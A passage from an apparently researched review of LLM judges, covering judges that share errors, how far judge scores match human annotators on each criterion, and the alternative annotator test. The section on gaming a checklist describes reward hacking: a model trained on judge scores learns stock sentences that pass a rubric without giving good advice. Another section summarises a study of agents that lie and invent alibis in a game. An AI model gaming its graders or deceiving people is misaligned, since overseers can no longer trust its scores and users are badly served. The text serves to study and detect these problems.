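Newer judges also share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined the most confident errors of Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing text. The three LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. People had often disagreed about those items, so some labels may be debatable.

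### Gaming a checklist

Biases become more harmful when developers train a model on a judge's scores, because the model can learn whatever the judge rewards. Suppose a model replies to the café owner, "Your costs exceed your income, but you could raise prices. Sign the lease." This reply gets all 8 points under the weighted café rubric, so training would reward the model for encouraging the user to take on a loss-making café.

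Even a fairly accurate judge can let this behaviour spread. Suppose 20% of a model's replies are good, 10% are bad but satisfy the checklist, and 70% are bad and fail it. A third of the passing replies are then bad. If training reinforces all passing replies equally, the pass rate could approach 100% while a third of the replies remain bad. That share could grow if the model learns stock sentences more easily than good judgement.

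Models can also game a direct rating, for instance with longer answers or more formatting. A published checklist gives them a more precise target, and a judge limited to the checklist cannot mark down a reply that meets every item but fails to do what the user asked. However, a split judge keeps its quotations, so a program can search them for a sentence that suddenly appears in thousands of replies.

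The evidence on gaming is indirect. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make models exploit their rewards sooner, but leave that question to future work. Gunjal and colleagues' weighted checklist produced worse models than an overall score did. Gaming could explain this result, but so could the other differences between the two methods.

Developers can watch for gaming by keeping some criteria out of training and having people grade a sample of replies. If the checklist score keeps rising but the human grades and the scores on the held-out criteria do not, the model is probably learning to satisfy the checklist without improving the quality it is meant to measure.

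## How closely judges agree with human annotators, and on which criteria

Human raters agree more on some qualities and tasks than on others, even when they use the same scale for every quality. Their agreement with LLM judges is just as uneven, so the criterion may matter more than whether the judge rates directly or extracts evidence, chooses a category and leaves the score to a rule.

### Five qualities on one scale

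Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had people and LLM judges directly rate replies to everyday requests, using the same method. Each rater read a reply and rated their agreement with five statements, each about a different quality, from 1 to 5. In the human group, 151 people rated 300 replies, with about three people per reply. The LLM score combined ratings from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no judge rated replies from its own company's models.

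For single replies, the correlation between the average human rating and the judge's score ranged from 0.14 for deference (staying within the user's framing and withholding judgement) to 0.60 for guardedness (refusing or showing caution). The table gives intraclass correlations for all five qualities.

| Quality | Between people | Between judges | Between people and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
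| Verbosity | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Boldness | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Deference | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The first column describes averaged ratings and the second describes single judges, so only the order of the criteria within each column can be compared. Guardedness and verbosity rank highest in all three. Raters can see a refusal or a string of disclaimers in the text, but to call a reply deferential they have to decide what the model should have said instead. Responsiveness does not fit this explanation, because people agreed least about it but the judges still matched their average fairly well.

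Noise in the human ratings limits how high these correlations can go. An average rating with reliability R cannot be expected to correlate with any other measure at more than √R, which is about 0.66 for guardedness and 0.45 for deference. The judges' correlation of 0.60 on guardedness is close to its limit, but their 0.14 on deference is far below its limit, so noise in the human ratings explains only part of the low correlation on deference.

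The same limit affects a claim about length bias. Across the 25 models, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, and the human ratings at 0.44. Contreras concludes that the judges mostly measured length while people gave it moderate weight. However, the human verbosity averages had a reliability of only 0.31, which caps their correlation with word count at about 0.56. Correcting for this raises 0.44 to roughly 0.79, which removes most of the gap.

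### Eight criteria on one kind of checklist

Even when judges use checklists, their agreement with human annotators varies by criterion. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, studied the effect of a user telling a model to answer as, say, a cardiologist. Three people and a judge, Qwen3.5-397B, answered the same yes/no questions about 100 pairs of responses, and the share of questions passed determined a score from 1 to 5. The judge had to quote evidence after giving each verdict. The table shows the range of the judge's kappa with the three annotators, over 2,443 checklist verdicts in all.

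| Criterion | Kappa with the judge |
|---|---|
| Reflects the assigned persona | 0.77–0.83 |
| Expert depth | 0.76–0.78 |
| Complete and usable procedure | 0.73–0.78 |
| Correct domain claims | 0.69–0.80 |
| No unsupported specifics | 0.49–0.63 |
| Keeps its commitments across turns | 0.43–0.57 |
| Suitable register | 0.36–0.54 |
| Keeps its style across turns | 0.06–0.51 |

Agreement was highest on reflecting a persona, although that sounds like the vaguest of these qualities. A named role probably gives annotators something definite to look for. No single passage settles whether style is consistent, and the annotators had to judge it over a whole conversation. Agreement varied even more across Rao and Callison-Burch's yes/no criteria for chemistry answers.

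High agreement with annotators on individual verdicts did not guarantee a stable result either. The original judge had agreed well with all three annotators on domain correctness, but when Gemini, GPT and Claude judges re-scored 200 pairs, the estimated effect of a persona on that criterion changed sign depending on the judge's model family.

### Small behaviours in a game of deception

*Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) broke deception into 23 small behaviours because it can be hard to recognise as a whole. The agents in the study played a Minecraft version of *Among Us*, in which hidden "imposters" kill other players and then lie about it in meetings. The behaviours include checking for witnesses before a kill, inventing an alibi and reporting the body of a player killed by one's own side. Qwen3.6-27B listed each occurrence with a quotation. Its kappa with human labels was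 0.709, compared with 0.792 between two people.

The game's private log also contained short statements of what an imposter was trying to do, such as faking a repair job to look busy. A judge seldom gets such direct evidence of intent from an ordinary transcript.

The two annotators co-wrote the study and were the main developers of the game. They had first devised separate lists of behaviours, then merged the finer categories and dropped one that only one of them had used. The kappa of 0.792 on the shared list therefore doesn't reflect their disagreement about which behaviours to include. As a check, a PhD student from outside the team annotated five games without seeing the list and arrived at 16 categories. Eight of the 23 behaviours on the list had an exact match among the student's categories, 11 had a broader or partial match, and four, all rare, had none.

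### Agent steps and financial tasks

*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) graded the individual steps of agents that carry out office, legal, travel and other tasks. Each task has its own behavioural anchors for four criteria: pursuing the right goal, working efficiently, using the available information and verifying results. For example, in a sales reconciliation, the anchor for a low verification score describes an agent that fails to notice mismatched counts. Claude Opus 4.8 returned a number for each criterion, and code combined the numbers.

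Three experts scored 50 steps with the same anchors after a practice session. Over 200 pairs of scores, the judge had a kappa of 0.851 and a correlation of 0.912 with the experts' average. Under the published prompt, the judge gives scores straight away and is not required to quote evidence. So a judge that rates narrow, anchored criteria directly can reach high agreement without a separate evidence step.

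In Cao, Li and colleagues' *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, an LLM judge chose the best of three attempts at each task. Four finance experts did the same for 100 tasks, and their choices agreed with the judge's at a kappa of 0.89. This validates the judge's choices between attempts, but it is little evidence that the benchmark's scores from 1 to 5 are accurate, because a judge can recognise the best of three attempts and still score them all too leniently.

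### Is it the method or the criterion?

Agreement seems to depend more on the criterion than on whether the judge splits its work into steps. In the persona study, one annotator's kappa with the judge ranged from 0.06 to 0.78 across criteria under a single method. Adding an extraction step in AutoSCORE changed weighted kappa by at most 0.15. The choice of model mattered about as much in the deception study, where five judges with the same list of behaviours had kappas from 0.547 (GPT-4.1) to 0.709.

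These ranges are only a rough guide, since criteria also differ in how often responses pass and how well people agree with each other. The method can also change the criterion. Breaking deception into behaviours such as witness checks and false alibis makes it easier to see, which is the purpose of behavioural anchors, but it also narrows the criterion. A judge could match people on all 23 behaviours and still miss a deceptive act that is not on the list.

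Separating the two effects would require people and judges to score the same items both directly and in split steps. None of the four criterion-by-criterion studies described here did this. People and judges all rated directly in Contreras's study, classified specific behaviours or answered checklist questions in the persona and deception studies, and used anchored scales in ClawTrack.

An evaluator could get the missing evidence by having two groups of annotators score 200 replies, one group using each method, and comparing both versions of the judge with both groups. If the split judge agreed more closely with both groups than the other judge did, that would be good evidence for splitting. If each judge agreed more closely only with the group that had used its own method, either judge's apparent advantage would depend on how people had produced the reference scores.

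### Why the figures do not form a ranking

The agreement figures differ in more than the quality of the judges:

| Study | Items | Judge | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contreras | 300 replies, five qualities | Three models combined | Correlation 0.14–0.60 | Intraclass correlation 0.18–0.43 |
| Ji and colleagues | 2,443 checklist verdicts | Qwen3.5-397B | Kappa 0.596–0.700 | Kappa 0.619 |
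| Ahn and colleagues | 23 behaviours in 48 games | Qwen3.6-27B | Kappa 0.709 | Kappa 0.792 |
| Wu, Zhu and colleagues | 50 steps, four criteria | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kappa 0.851 | Kappa 0.874, among the experts who wrote rubrics |

One difference is that ClawTrack compares its judge with an average of three people. Averaging removes some of the human noise, which raises the correlation even if the judge is no better. If the judge and the people measure the same quality and their errors are independent, the expected correlation is

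$$r = \sqrt{\rho_J \cdot \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

Here ρ is the reliability of one person's scores, k is the number of people averaged, and ρ_J is the reliability of the judge. Suppose two people's scores have a correlation of 0.50:

| Judge | Correlation with one person | Correlation with the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| As noisy as a person | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Free of noise | 0.71 | 0.87 |

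A judge exactly as good as one person would score 0.61 against the average, while people reach only 0.50 with each other, so the higher score doesn't show that the judge outperforms people. For a fair comparison, the person must also be scored against the average of others. Even without averaging, the judge's consistency alone may explain why two of the three annotators in the persona study had a higher kappa with the judge (0.693 and 0.700) than the annotators had with each other (0.619).

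Measured agreement also depends on which replies are sampled. Contreras selected the 300 replies to include low, middle and high judge scores, and warns that this wider range raises the agreement figures. On those replies, the human and judge averages for each model correlated at 0.78 for guardedness. The correlation was 0.63 when the judge's averages came from all 2,500 replies.

The deception study pools decisions on all 23 behaviours into one kappa per agent, so common behaviours dominate the result. In the first experiment's 192 games, fake repair jobs, stalking and accusations against innocent players made up half of the judge's roughly 11,200 labels, while deliberately sacrificing a teammate appeared once. A kappa of 0.709 therefore gives almost no information about whether the judge recognises the rare behaviours.

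Developers also tend to validate their own judges. The annotators in the deception study had written the list that the judge applied, and the team chose Qwen3.6-27B partly because it had the highest kappa of five models on the same 48 games. On two games played by a different model, the kappa between people was 0.827, while Qwen's fell to 0.623 and the best judge, Kimi-K2.5, reached 0.661. Two games are a small sample, but the results suggest that the first comparison understates how far judges' agreement with people falls below agreement among people.

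In ClawTrack, Claude Opus 4.8 generated most of the rubrics from experts' examples and then graded with them. The human validators used the same rubrics, so their agreement with Claude shows that both applied the anchors similarly, but not that independent experts would have chosen those anchors. A stronger test would have an outside team write its own criteria and grade a new sample.

### Replacing one of the human raters

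Whether a judge could replace a human rater is a more practical question than whether kappa passes 0.8. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 631 German answers by students of economics and medicine. Between two and five people had graded the answers on 103 criteria. The study tested 15 open-weight models with 523 prompt configurations.

Replacing one person with the best combination of model and prompt kept agreement among the raters the same or raised it on 91 of the 103 criteria. That combination was the best of many, and identifying it requires human grades. The result also depends on how well the people agreed originally. If their Krippendorff's alpha is only 0.30, a replacement that keeps it at 0.30 counts as a success, though the grades remain unreliable. Baumartz and colleagues conclude that validation against human ratings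 is still necessary.

They also used the alternative annotator test, which LLMs passed on 90 criteria. The test leaves out one person at a time and asks who comes closer to the remaining people, the judge or the person left out. Suppose three people, A, B and C, classify five leap-year replies, and A is left out first:

| Reply | A | B | C | Judge | Closer to B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Tie |
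| 2 | Wavers | Holds | Holds | Holds | Judge |
| 3 | Abandons | Abandons | Wavers | Wavers | Tie |
| 4 | Abandons | Abandons | Abandons | Wavers | A |
| 5 | Holds | Wavers | Holds | Wavers | Tie |

A tie counts for both sides. With A left out, the judge and A are each at least as close as the other on four of the five replies, so both score 0.8. With B or C left out instead, the judge scores 0.8 and the omitted annotator scores 1.0.

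The evaluator sets an allowance in advance, because a slightly worse rater may be worth using if it is much cheaper. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge wins against a person if it scores more than that person's result minus 0.2. It wins against A (0.8 is more than 0.6) but not against B or C (0.8 is not more than 0.8). A judge must win against at least half of the people to pass, so this one fails. A real test needs far more replies, because each win must also be statistically significant.

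A judge that misses every rare case can still pass the test, just as it can get a high AC1 coefficient. Suppose three people agree that 10 of 100 transcripts are deceptive, and a judge calls all 100 honest. The judge scores 0.9 and the people score 1.0, so the judge passes with an allowance of 0.2. An evaluator who cares about the rare cases should also run the test on the deceptive transcripts alone, where this judge would score zero.

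### When people disagree for good reason

The test treats the remaining annotators as the standard, so a judge does well by agreeing with the majority. That is sensible if the minority made a mistake, but sometimes annotators disagree without anyone being mistaken. Suppose a user asks for a resignation letter, and the model writes it without mentioning that the user will lose a bonus by leaving this month. One annotator calls the reply deferential because a good adviser would have mentioned the bonus. Another thinks the reply is fine because the user is an adult and got the letter they asked for.

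Asking annotators for their evidence and reasons helps show why they disagree. If one overlooked the date of the bonus, pointing it out may settle the matter. If they read the word "deferential" differently, the anchor needs rewriting. If they saw the same facts and understood the anchor the same way but disagree about what an assistant owes its user, more annotation will only measure the split more precisely.

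An average hides such a split. If half of the annotators give the letter a 1 and half give it a 5, the average is 3, a score that nobody chose. A judge that answers 3 has a mean squared error of 4 against the individual scores, while a judge that answers 1 or 5 has an error of 8. Calibrating a judge to averaged scores therefore trains it to give a compromise score that may not represent any annotator's view. If the evaluator keeps the individual labels, they can report that half of the annotators objected and test whether the judge can predict that share.

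Sometimes an organisation needs a single standard. A developer might decide that its assistant should always mention a serious financial loss, and write that into the anchor. An exam board could set a fixed deduction for a missing section of law, on which the Thai examiners differed widely. Agreement will probably then rise, but only because everyone applies the chosen standard, not because the annotators who preferred another one had been making errors.

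On some criteria, it is better to withhold the judge's scores or give them less weight. The persona study reports register and consistency of style only descriptively. The judge's kappa on style was 0.51 with one annotator and 0.06 with another, so a different annotator could have reversed the conclusion about whether the judge was usable. Contreras set a minimum correlation between judges of 0.65 before collecting data. Responsiveness, boldness and deference fell below it, so the study requires human ratings as the main evidence for those three qualities.
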